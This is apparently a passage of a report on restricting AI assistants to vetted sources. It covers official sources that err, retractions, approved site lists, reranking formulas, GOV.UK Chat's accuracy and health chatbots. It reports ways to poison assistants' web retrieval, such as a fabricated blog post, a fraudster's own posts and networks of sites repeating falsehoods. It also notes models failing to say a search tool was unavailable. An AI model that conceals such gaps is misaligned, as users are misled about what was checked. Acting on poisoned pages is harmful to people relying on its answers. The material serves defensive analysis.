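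The assistant could even improve its score by replacing the four failing news sites with worse sources, such as obscure blogs, because the blogs would have no rating and all of its rated sources would pass. Any finding about how credible the sources are therefore needs to include the share of citations that had no rating. Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020) showed a similar problem in *Higher Ground?*, which compared several published lists of fake news sites and found that the choice of list changed how common fake news appeared to be on Twitter during the 2016 US election campaign.

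### When the official source is disputed

In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, changed its web page on autism and vaccines to suggest that vaccines may cause autism (Techdirt, *Clown Show*, 2025). The agency argued that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based, because studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism.

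The argument asks studies to rule out any effect, however small, which no study can do. Studies can show how large an effect could still be. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid and colleagues, 2019) followed 657,461 Danish children. The vaccinated children had 0.93 times the autism risk of the unvaccinated, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. At the upper end of that range, the vaccine would raise the risk by 2 per cent. Children get that vaccine after their first birthday. *Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Childhood* (Andersson and colleagues, 2025) studied vaccines that children get earlier. In 1.2 million Danish children, it found no increase in autism with the amount of aluminium received from vaccines.

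The CDC's page is misleading, but it is still authoritative in the ordinary sense because the agency has the recognised responsibility for this subject. A domain list that included the CDC before the change would still include it afterwards. *Vaccines don’t cause autism. Here’s how we know*, from the American consumer group CSPI, gives the answer that the research supports, but CSPI is not a medical institution, a government body or a journal. An assistant that followed the rule from Consumer Reports to the letter would accept the CDC's page and reject CSPI's.

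KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that in 2023 ChatGPT cited specific agencies such as the CDC only for questions about COVID or vaccines. For most other health claims, it suggested consulting trusted sources without naming any.

The White House launched America.gov, an AI assistant, on 29 September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". Gounder, an internist and epidemiologist, asked it 37 questions on autism, vaccines and other subjects for CBS News. She reported in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it got some right and some wrong. Its health answers cited agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC. On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could give patients a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country.

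For the first premise, where each error began matters more than how many there are. The official page may be wrong, and the model may have repeated it accurately, as its makers promised. The page may be right but the model may have misreported it, or the page may not cover the question and the model may have filled the gap from memory. Only the first kind of error counts against the choice of sources. To identify it, a tester has to compare the answer with the cited page, and the page with the research. If America.gov told a parent that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism, the answer would match the cited page but contradict the research.

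Official sources can also be right when officials are wrong. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) contrasted the president's claim that the country was "requiring 72 jabs" for children with the chatbot's answer that the CDC gives guidance to clinicians and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. The chatbot also used Bureau of Labor Statistics figures to contradict his claim that grocery prices had come way down. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) reported the same pattern on the day of the launch.

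An official figure is authoritative only on what it counts. In one of Legum's examples, the chatbot responded to a claim that tens of thousands of farms went bankrupt under President Biden by citing the 139 Chapter 12 bankruptcies in 2023. The claim was still far from true, but 139 is an incomplete count even for that year, because Chapter 12 is a procedure for family farmers and some farms file under other chapters.

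Developers should therefore keep using government sources when one page goes wrong, and check whether new evidence supports a change in position. If an agency reverses its position and cites a large new trial, the assistant should probably follow. If it reverses its position without new evidence, and comparable bodies abroad keep theirs, the developer has good reason to suspend that page while continuing to use the agency's others. In December 2025 a World Health Organization (WHO) committee reviewed the evidence again and found no link between vaccines and autism, so comparing the CDC page with the WHO's findings would have flagged it within weeks.

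Sometimes the official source is unavailable. *Looking for vaccines?*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that the CDC-run website for finding vaccines had stopped working. An assistant allowed to use only that site could not help someone find a pharmacy with vaccines, although pharmacies know what they stock.

### Retracted papers and outdated guidelines

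Peer review catches some errors but misses others, and journals can take years to correct them. In 1998 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published the paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that started the modern scare about autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. The journal retracted it in 2010. For those twelve years, a rule that accepted papers in reputable journals would have accepted this one. In 2020 the same journal took only 13 days to retract a study of hydroxychloroquine as a COVID treatment, after the company that supplied the data would not let independent reviewers examine it.

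Retracting a paper doesn't change the credibility score of the domain that hosts it. The paper stays on the journal's website with a retraction notice, but copies elsewhere may lack the notice. If the retrieval system splits papers into passages, the passage that reaches the model may not include the notice either. A fairly good technical remedy is to have a program check each paper's identifier against the Retraction Watch database of retractions before showing the paper to the model. Crossref, a non-profit that registers identifiers for scholarly papers, has made the database free to use. The check can't identify a flawed paper until the journal retracts it, which can take years.

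Old guidelines are harder to catch because they can become outdated without anyone doing anything wrong. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents not to give peanuts to children at high risk of allergies until age three. It dropped the advice in 2008 for lack of evidence. Du Toit and colleagues then tested the opposite approach in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (2015). Among infants whose skin test had shown no reaction to peanut, 13.7 per cent of those who avoided it were allergic at age five, compared with 1.9 per cent of those who ate it regularly. US guidelines from 2017 recommend introducing peanut early, and for some high-risk infants as early as four to six months, after allergy testing.

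An assistant that found the 2000 guideline would cite a highly respected body for advice that could make an allergy more likely. Ranking recent documents higher would help, but it would also demote old guidelines that are still sound. The program needs to check whether a document has been replaced. The National Guideline Clearinghouse, a public US government database, required its guidelines to be no more than about five years old. It closed in 2018 when its funding ended.

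### The objection from concentrated authority

If assistants used by a billion people all answer from the same short list of sources, a few institutions gain great power over what people believe. People who consult different newspapers, doctors and friends make different mistakes and may correct one another, whereas a shared list gives everyone the same mistakes. The official citations attached to those mistakes may also help them spread. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) mentions research suggesting that people can be more willing to share a false claim when it is attributed to an authoritative source.

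Honest institutions can make such mistakes. In March 2020 the WHO stated as fact on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. That July, 239 scientists publicly urged health authorities to recognise that it could spread through the air, and the WHO later accepted that it does. An assistant restricted to official health bodies would have told people in the spring of 2020 that COVID-19 was not airborne, contradicting scientists who turned out to be right.

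A government can also pressure an assistant's sources or interfere with the assistant itself. On the morning of America.gov's launch, Legum got an answer about grocery prices that contradicted the president. By the afternoon the chatbot refused the question, and by the evening it was answering such questions again. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) found that some users got answers about the 2020 election while others got refusals. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports speculation that the administration had interfered. Legum blames the administration outright, but hurried changes to a new product could also explain the intermittent refusals. Either way, users couldn't find out why an answer had disappeared.

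Defenders of approved lists reply that open-web retrieval shifts the power to choose sources to whoever designs the search ranking, and to companies and campaigners that know how to rank well. With a published list, outsiders can at least see who is on it and dispute the choices. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks unfiltered search is neutral, but it supports only lists that developers publish, along with any changes to them.

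A developer can also spread the authority among more institutions. Suppose three bodies each give the wrong answer to 5 per cent of questions, and their errors are independent. If the assistant follows the majority on yes-or-no questions, its error rate is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent.

This calculation depends almost entirely on the bodies being independent. If two of them copy the third, the rate stays at 5 per cent, and health agencies do read the same studies and borrow from one another's advice. Adding institutions from other countries protects well against political pressure in one country, but less well against a mistake that a whole profession shares, such as the early view of how COVID spread.

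The remaining option is for the assistant to report disagreement instead of picking a winner. In 2020 this would have served users well by telling them that many specialists disputed the WHO's position. Applied to the CDC's autism page, the same policy would present a settled question as an open one. The cases differ because the scientists in 2020 could point to outbreaks that were hard to explain without airborne spread, while the CDC's new text relied on the fact that studies can't prove a complete absence of risk. A list of approved domains can't capture this difference, so the developer has to choose someone who can judge the evidence to review disputed cases.

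## Ways to restrict an assistant to vetted sources

A developer can limit an assistant to trustworthy sources in five main ways. From strictest to loosest, the assistant can show answers that experts wrote, look up values in a database, retrieve passages from a closed collection (a fixed set of vetted documents), search only approved websites, or search the whole web and rank reliable sources higher. The stricter methods leave the language model less room for error but cover fewer questions.

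### Showing an answer that experts wrote

The strictest method is to show users only answers that experts wrote in advance. The system compares the user's question with a set of common questions the experts have answered. If one is close enough, the system displays the expert's answer word for word. If none is, the assistant has to decline or fall back on a less strict method.

Microsoft uses prepared answers in Copilot Health, a separate space for health questions within its Copilot assistant. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) promises answer cards written by experts at Harvard Health. The cards appear alongside the assistant's own responses and don't replace them.

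When an assistant shows vetted cards verbatim, the model can't garble them, but the system can still pick the wrong one. For example, a parent might ask how much paracetamol to give for a fever without mentioning that the patient is four years old. A card on adult doses would match the question almost perfectly and be accurate, but the dose would be wrong for the child. This is a realistic risk, since Nolan (2026) reports in *Microsoft launches Copilot Health, a dedicated space for personal health data* that one in seven personal health queries to Copilot concerned someone other than the user. The developer can require a closer match before the system shows a card, but then fewer questions will get one.

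Coverage is the main weakness of cards. Microsoft's consumer products answer more than 50 million health questions a day, so even if cards covered half of them, more than 25 million a day would need another method. Upkeep is more manageable. If a publisher had 5,000 cards and an expert spent an hour a year checking each, that would take about three full-time staff. Each new language or country adds work, because medicines and vaccine schedules differ.

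### Looking up a value in a database

Often the user needs only a number or a name. In that case the model can turn the question into a database query, and a program can fetch the value. For a passport fee, the query might specify an adult, a renewal and an application by post. The database returns $95, and the model or a fixed template puts the figure into a sentence.

Google's DataGemma, a pair of open models released in 2024, grounds statistics in Data Commons, Google's public collection of figures from bodies such as the United Nations and national census offices. One model writes an answer with a short query next to each statistic. A program translates each query into the database's terms and fetches the official figure for comparison with the model's. If the model writes that 12 per cent of adults in a county have diabetes and Data Commons has 9.8 per cent, the comparison shows the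 discrepancy. The other model writes its queries before an answer is written, and the system gives the resulting tables to the model that answers.

The remaining risk is that the query doesn't match the question. The program might fetch the diabetes rate for all ages, or for the wrong year, and the user would get an official statistic that answers a different question. A database also can't provide explanations or advice. The program could look up the fee for a passport, but not whether someone should renew before changing their name, unless somebody has turned the relevant rules into fields.

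Correcting a database is much easier than correcting a model's weights. A clerk changes one cell, and every later answer uses the new value. However, somebody has to make each change promptly, and a new kind of fee may require a new column. Copilot Health has this problem with its search for doctors, which uses American provider directories and lets people filter by specialty, location, language and insurance. Gross and colleagues call the directories "real-time", but a lookup will still return old information if a clinic hasn't reported that it no longer takes an insurance plan.

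### Retrieving from a closed collection

Most official assistants have to explain rules as well as look up figures, so they retrieve passages and have a model write the answer. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, does this using only guidance from the government's website. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) puts that guidance at 80,000 pages. The Government Digital Service, which runs the website, launched the assistant in its phone app in May 2026.

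Much of the work of restricting an assistant to vetted sources happens before anyone asks a question. According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a program uses information about each page to favour authoritative, up-to-date guidance and to leave out pages containing personal details. It then splits the pages into sections with their headings attached. Without the headings, a passage reading "The fee is $95" wouldn't show which applicant or document the fee applies to.

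A model first classifies each question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something the guidance can answer. The system then searches for passages by meaning and reorders them using weights for different document types. The engineers developed these weights with content specialists after reviewing every document type on the site. Anthropic's Claude then writes an answer from the top passages and links to the pages it used. Separate checks block inappropriate questions beforehand and validate the answer afterwards.

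The developers instruct Claude to use only GOV.UK guidance. This instruction makes Claude less likely to answer from knowledge it learned in training, such as an old tax threshold, but can't rule this out.

Government departments do much of the upkeep for GOV.UK Chat, because they already maintain its source pages for human readers. Other developers have to keep track of many publishers. In September 2026 the Canadian retailer Loblaw launched PC Chat, a health assistant. CP24's *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026) reports that it uses more than 1,000 Canadian clinical sources, from provincial vaccine guidelines to charities such as Diabetes Canada. Its information on medicines comes from product monographs, which are detailed official descriptions of each drug. CP24 describes the assistant as "trained" on these sources, but PC Chat links to the ones it used,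 which suggests retrieval. If each source changed twice a year, Loblaw would have to process about eight changes every working day.

Even within one organisation, people may not agree on which documents belong in the collection. In *Ground Truth Heterogeneity*, Alaie, Vallgren and Sandberg (2026) studied a chatbot for non-clinical use in a Swedish county's healthcare organisation. They found that the main obstacle to building a reliable collection was differences in how people handled knowledge, at levels from the whole organisation down to individual employees. They also found a trade-off between the accuracy of answers and their relevance to the user's situation. For instance, a single county-wide rule is easier to check but may not describe how a particular ward does things.

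The search also needs maintenance. The Government Digital Service's assistant covers too many topics for its developers to fix individual bad answers with special rules. Each change has to improve answers in general, so they test changes against prepared sets of questions. This makes sense for a large system, but a user who reports a wrong answer about, say, a driving licence may have to wait for a general improvement.

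### How accurate GOV.UK Chat is

GOV.UK Chat's developers have published more about its accuracy than most commercial developers have about their assistants. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest test to 90 per cent in the latest. The assistant answered 88 per cent of the questions within its scope and took 10.7 seconds on average. More than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions over two public pilots, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 of those questions in the second pilot.

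Experts and automated tools graded the answers. They counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published government content, so partial answers made up many of the failures. But they checked facts against GOV.UK itself, so an answer that faithfully repeated an error from a guidance page could pass. The 90 per cent figure is therefore closer to a measure of how often GOV.UK supported the answers than of how often they were correct.

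If the 90 per cent refers only to questions the assistant answered, then out of 100 questions within its scope, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one and 12 get none.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British organisation that helps people who can't afford tax advice, tried the assistant in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a good answer about whether someone with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return. When the group asked about giving a house to a sister, the assistant said there would be no capital gains tax, but British tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

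Whether a third answer was right depended on income the user hadn't mentioned. The group asked whether a person with a £33,000 pension would have to repay a winter heating payment, and the assistant began with a confident "No". People have to repay it if their total taxable income is over £35,000, so someone who also earned £3,000 in rent would have to. The answer later suggested checking total income, but a hurried reader might not read that far.

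LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax seemed to be below 90 per cent, though its sample was much smaller than the official one. Tax has been among the most popular subjects since the assistant's release, so an average across all topics may overstate its accuracy. The assistant draws only on official guidance, so unreliable websites can't have caused these mistakes.

Other claims about GOV.UK Chat are harder to assess. The Government Digital Service says it scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but gives no scores for those assistants. It also reports that 73 per cent of app users found the assistant useful and 64 per cent were satisfied, but those percentages appear to come from 45 survey responses. Users can also be satisfied with a wrong answer, as the person giving away a house probably would have been.

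### Searching only approved websites

A developer who wants wider coverage can approve publishers instead of individual documents. The assistant searches the web, but only pages from approved domains can enter the model's input. If the passport office changes its fee page, the assistant can use the new version as soon as the search engine has indexed it, and nobody has to add it to a collection.

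A system can apply its list of approved sites before or after searching, which affects how many pages the model can use. Suppose a search returns 20 pages, two of them from approved sites. If the system filters the results after the search, the model has only those two pages to work from, and for an unusual question it may have none. If the system searches only approved sites, it can return 20 approved pages, though the lower-ranked ones may have little to do with the question.

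A list of approved sites lets in everything on those sites and shuts out every useful page elsewhere, such as a small clinic's opening hours or a manufacturer's instructions for its own blood-pressure monitor.

The list also needs regular checking. Organisations merge and change their web addresses, and if one lets an old address lapse, a stranger can buy it and inherit its place on the list. An international assistant needs different lists for different countries. A parent in Canada who asks when a baby should have its next vaccine needs the provincial schedule, and even an excellent American page could give the wrong month.

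### Ranking the open web by reliability

The loosest method excludes nothing but gives reliable sources an advantage. Ordinary retrieval ranks passages by how similar they are to the question. This favours forum posts, whose writers tend to use the same words as the person asking. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, correct for it by multiplying the similarity by a number for the type of source:

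score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

Here q is the question, d is a document and s is the type of source it comes from. The reliability prior λ(s) is how much to trust that type of source before reading the document. The two researchers set the priors by judgement. Peer-reviewed papers got 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, organisations' reports 0.70, blogs 0.50, user-generated posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30.

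Suppose someone asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with their blood-pressure tablets, and the search finds four pages.

| Page | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post about this combination | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.360 |
| Health agency page about this combination | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| News article about this combination | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.675 |
| Health agency page about a different painkiller | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.450 |

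The forum post ties for first place when results are ranked by similarity alone. After reranking, it comes last, and the health agency's page ties with the news article at the top. But the agency's page about the wrong painkiller also outranks the forum post about the right one. With these priors, any government page with a similarity above 0.44 outranks every forum post, even one that matches the question perfectly. That is reasonable for questions about drug safety but would be a poor rule for questions about fixing a dishwasher.

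Reranking also can't promote a page that the search didn't return. The researchers' system first retrieves the 15 documents most similar to the question, then uses the formula to choose the best five, so a health agency's page that ranks sixteenth in the search is never scored.

The researchers tested the method on 120 health documents and ten questions about topics such as vaccine safety and cancer screening. Ten of the documents contained false or misleading medical claims, which the researchers had written to resemble the questions. Reranking increased the number of relevant documents in the top five results from 24 to 36, out of 50 places across the ten questions. The number of planted documents fell only from 16 to 14. It fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two, and every question still had at least one planted document in its top five.

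The large gain in relevance is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the researchers counted any document on the right topic as relevant, whatever its source. The priors contain no information about topics, so they could raise relevance only because the on-topic documents in this collection came mostly from highly rated types of source. In a collection where forums had the best material, the same formula would make the results worse.

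The planted documents probably survived because the collection is so small that it has few reliable documents on each topic. A false post with a similarity of 0.90 and a prior of 0.30 scores 0.27, which still ranks it above a government page on another subject with a similarity of 0.25. The researchers suggest that false documents sometimes rose in the ranking because reranking pushed down accurate ones with low priors.

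The test was also easier than the real web. The planted documents were accurately labelled as user-generated or AI-generated, so the formula was bound to penalise them. Documents falsely labelled as a more trusted type were harder to suppress. Web pages have no such labels, so a program has to guess each page's type from its address or text. The results also depended on the choice of priors. On four of the questions, relevance rose from 0.50 to 0.80 with the original priors, but only to 0.55 when the researchers made the priors more similar.

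Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon call their results exploratory and did no significance testing. With ten questions, a difference of two planted documents could easily be due to chance. The formula is still useful as a transparent way to prefer good sources, and it loses less coverage than an approved list. But somebody has to maintain the priors, probably with a separate set for each subject. The researchers tested updating the priors automatically after each question, but this relied on knowing which documents were relevant and which were false, and a working assistant doesn't know that.

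### What health assistants promise

Health companies advertise their vetted sources the most, but their descriptions often leave the method unclear. Gross and colleagues describe Copilot Health as "elevating" information from credible health organisations in 50 countries, which Microsoft's clinical team has verified. That could mean the assistant uses only approved sources or merely ranks them higher, and the difference matters to a user whose question no approved organisation covers. The announcement gives no accuracy figure, but it mentions an external panel of over 230 physicians and certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. The certificate concerns how Microsoft runs the service, so it isn't evidence that the answers are right.

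Apple has made the stricter promise that its Apple Health AI Usage Study app, released in November 2026, answers only from trusted medical research. Inquisitr's *Apple seeks up to 200,000 U.S. participants for AI health study* (2026) names *Nature*, *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* among the app's sources. The answers link to peer-reviewed papers. Landi (2026) reports in *HLTH26* that the underlying technology comes from OpenEvidence, a start-up.

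OpenEvidence normally serves doctors and uses their language. Apple's own technology therefore turns its material into plain English, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026). This helps the reader, but a warning or qualification can get lost in the process. If a paper reports that a drug helped adults with severe asthma, the plain version must not drop "adults" or "severe".

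The study will examine whether people trust and understand the answers, find them helpful and get more out of doctor visits. These are sensible things to measure, given an Oxford study cited by ABC News in which chatbots identified conditions in clinical cases nearly 95 per cent of the time, while ordinary users reached the right answer less than 35 per cent of the time. But participants' ratings can't establish whether the answers are accurate, since most people can't check a medical answer. Apple released no accuracy results with the launch.

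OpenAI uses "grounded" in another sense. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), its January announcement of the product now called Health in ChatGPT, the word means that answers draw on the user's own medical records and health app data. If someone asks whether their cholesterol is too high, the test result comes from their records, but the threshold for "too high" has to come from the model's weights or a web search, which the January version offered. Neither that announcement nor *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), from July, names a list of approved medical sources.

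Even personal records can mislead when they are out of date. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on a patient's medication list after the patient has stopped taking it. The assistant could then warn about an interaction that no longer applies, even though the records fully support the warning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores of 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, which grades answers to difficult clinical tasks. The scores are adjusted for length because longer answers have more chances to earn points. They measure answer quality but not whether the answers rest on vetted sources, so they can't be compared with GOV.UK Chat's 90 per cent.

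Restricting an assistant to vetted sources only within a special health section can miss most health conversations. In OpenAI's early testing, people with access to a separate health space had more than 70 per cent of their health conversations outside it. They raised allergies while looking for recipes and injuries while planning a weekend.

### How much looking things up helps

The obvious test is to ask the same model the same questions with web search on and then off, and grade both sets of answers the same way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published figures that come close to this comparison, but none that match it exactly.

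OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on past conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results don't separate answers that used search from those that didn't. The error rates would also be much higher than in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations that had already gone wrong.

An older chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, covers four models that could all search the web. GPT-5's reasoning version made at least one major factual error in 4.8 per cent of its responses, and its faster version did so in 11.6 per cent. The earlier models o3 and GPT-4o had rates of 22.0 and 20.6 per cent. The worst rate was more than four times the best despite the same web access, so accuracy depends a good deal on the model that searches and reads. A developer who connects a weak model to excellent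 sources may still get poor answers.

Google's results come from FACTS, a set of tests with separate parts for memory and search. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in late 2025, scored 76.4 per cent on the memory test and 83.8 per cent on the search test. The 7.4-point difference can't simply be credited to search, because the two tests use different questions. The memory test uses facts from Wikipedia that were difficult for simpler models, while the search test includes topics absent from the training data. Without search, the model would presumably do far worse on those topics.

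The change between versions is more informative. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55 per cent fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search test and 35 per cent fewer on the memory test. Working backwards gives an error rate of about 36 per cent for the older model on both tests.

Anthropic reports that, without search, its model Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. This shows why an error rate means little without the abstention rate. A model that declined nine questions in ten could have a very low error rate and be almost useless.

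Data Science Dojo, a training company, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent without tools and 65.0 per cent with them on the same questions, from a collection of very hard specialist questions called Humanity's Last Exam. Tools therefore removed about a tenth of the errors. These tools can include running code as well as searching, and few of the questions have answers that can simply be looked up. Search should help far more with a question about, for example, a passport fee that changed last month.

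Users also need to know whether the assistant searched. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and recorded how often the final message didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Without that disclosure, a user may think the assistant checked the passport office's page when it actually gave last year's fee from its training data.

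Search can improve a model's overall accuracy while making some of its answers worse. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly from memory and 82 with search. Search may have corrected 12 answers and harmed none, or it may have corrected 20 and made 8 wrong that were right before.

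## How unreliable web pages get into answers

The second premise of the argument for grounding is that the search finds reliable pages. Without them, it can't correct the model's memory. A search of a closed collection may miss the right page, but someone has vetted everything it returns. On the open web, the search can return a false page instead of the right one, because a false page can match the query just as well.

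Unreliable pages get into answers most easily when hardly any good pages exist on the question, or when the user's wording steers the search towards poor ones. People also write pages for assistants to pick up, and some run networks of sites that repeat the same falsehood.

### Questions with few good pages

Suppose a system passes the ten best-matching passages to the model. A new page with a false figure for the adult passport fee has to compete with the official page and hundreds of others for one of those ten places, but a false page on a subject nobody else has written about may have no competition.

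Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tried manipulating AI answers after a tip that doing so was easy and widespread. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he posted an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, including the results of a contest in South Dakota. He made it all up in 20 minutes. Germain reports in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that ChatGPT and Google's AI tools then told people he was the champion, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

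The trick was easier because the subject was obscure. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for the topic is a flat line, so there were no competing pages to outrank. The test therefore doesn't show that one blog post could change what an assistant tells people about passport fees or vaccines. But many questions that matter to people are nearly as obscure, such as whether a new supplement works or whether a local builder is any good.

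Private individuals are another subject with few good pages. In August 2026, US prosecutors charged an Oregon man who allegedly posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player while an accomplice acted as his financial adviser. The FBI alleges that they took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to a court document that Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, search engines and AI "occasionally" confirmed that he played for the 49ers, because of his own false social media posts. He also shared screenshots of an AI Overview that described him as a wide receiver for the team.

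These are allegations, and *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon, 2026) stresses that a criminal complaint is only an accusation. AI Overviews can't have been essential to the scheme, because it began in February 2022, according to Fortune (2026), more than two years before Google launched them. The man also allegedly met most of the victims through dating apps.

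The case is still a good example of a search that can't find the relevant evidence. The team's roster is the authoritative source, and it would have settled the matter because the man's name isn't on it. But retrieval looks for passages that mention a name, so it finds his posts and misses the roster. It is also unlikely to find a page saying he doesn't play for the 49ers, because nobody publishes pages like that about strangers. The women thought they were getting a second opinion, but the answer came from the man's own posts.

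Unreliable pages can also get into answers when a good page disappears. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* reports that scammers built convincing copies of the British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley's website after the company stopped trading independently. ChatGPT's shopping results then included fake stores. Researchers suspect that the scammers also planted material to help their pages into AI recommendations. Even without that material, shoppers were still searching for the name, and the shop that would have been the obvious result was gone.

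### Questions that steer the search

A mistake in the user's question can carry over into the search query. If someone asks why the passport fee has gone up to $120, the query may well include "$120". The search will then favour pages that contain this figure, such as a commercial site that charges $120 for help with the form. The official page lists $95, so it matches less well.

Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test that asked AI assistants leading questions about an invented brand, Xarumei. Some asked about a defective product or a Black Friday sales jump, neither of which existed. ChatGPT got 53 or 54 of 56 questions right, mostly by using the brand's website and pointing out what didn't exist. Microsoft's Copilot handled neutral questions but did badly on leading ones. Perplexity, an assistant built around web search,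 failed about 40 per cent of the questions, partly by confusing the brand with the phone maker Xiaomi. Google's Gemini often didn't treat Xarumei as real because it couldn't find the brand. Later in the test, a fake investigation of the brand misled some of the assistants.

Ahrefs sells marketing software and graded the answers itself, and one imaginary brand is a small sample. But the assistants' results differed enough to suggest that an assistant can avoid giving a false answer even when the question contains a false assumption.

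### Pages written for assistants

Companies have adapted their websites to search engines for decades, and they now do the same for AI assistants. Much of this is harmless. If the passport office states the fee in a plain sentence under a clear heading, both people and retrieval systems will find it more easily. But the same techniques work equally well for a false page, and people with something to sell often put more effort into them than a government office does.

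Somebody who controls many sites can go further and crowd accurate pages out of the model's input. Suppose again that the model receives ten passages, and that one accurate page competes with a false story on 50 websites. If the copies match the query about as well as the accurate page, they could fill nine or all ten places. The system can discard word-for-word copies, but rewritten or translated ones are harder to detect. The repetition may then also affect which claim the model treats as true.

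### How often assistants cite unreliable sites

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) measured how often bad sources turn up on subjects where misinformation is common. It used 100 claims from the archives of fact-checking organisations, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the Russia-Ukraine war and local matters in various countries. Most of the claims are false or disputed, such as the claim that mRNA vaccines alter human DNA, but a few have good support, including one that vitamin A can help treat measles.

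The team reworded the claims so that a search would not lead straight back to the original fact-check. They asked four assistants (ChatGPT with GPT-4o, ChatGPT with GPT-5, Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen Chat) about each claim in six ways, three as a fact-checker and three as someone who already believed it. A program typed the questions into the assistants' ordinary websites with search switched on, which produced 600 conversations per assistant and nearly 29,000 citations in all.

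They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check's scores, and counted government and research sites as credible.

| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Non-credible, Russia-Ukraine claims | Sources per conversation | Conversations citing disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 4.6% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 20 | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 6 | 3.5% |
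| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8 | 4% |

The remaining sources had mixed ratings. They may also include unrated sites, because the paper's text excludes these from the calculation but its scoring formula gives them a score of zero.

Non-credible sources were rare, but an assistant that cites many sources is more likely to include one. Only 2 per cent of GPT-5's sources were non-credible, yet 15 per cent of its conversations cited at least one disinformation site. Perplexity cited fewer than a third as many sources and had far fewer such conversations.

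A citation to a bad site doesn't always mean a bad answer, since an assistant may cite Russia's foreign ministry just to report what Russia claims. Vykopal and colleagues therefore also split the answers into single checkable claims and had a language model compare each with the cited pages. Non-credible sources supported between 0.1 per cent of the claims (Perplexity) and 1.4 per cent (GPT-5). Qwen Chat rarely cited non-credible sources, but when it cited at least one, they supported about 60 per cent of the factual claims in the answer.

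The user's attitude made no statistically significant difference overall to the share of non-credible sources. GPT-4o's share was 1.8 per cent for the fact-checker and 2.7 per cent for the believer, but the other assistants' shares hardly changed. The test may understate the effect, because one of the fact-checker's three prompts began "Given that", followed by the claim, and asked for evidence, as a believer would.

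In 58 of the 600 conversations, GPT-5 switched on its extended reasoning, or "thinking", without being asked. In those conversations, 85.8 per cent of its sources were credible and 0.4 per cent were non-credible, compared with 69.8 and 2.2 per cent in the rest. On the Russia-Ukraine claims, the credible share was 85.8 per cent with thinking and 66.6 per cent without.

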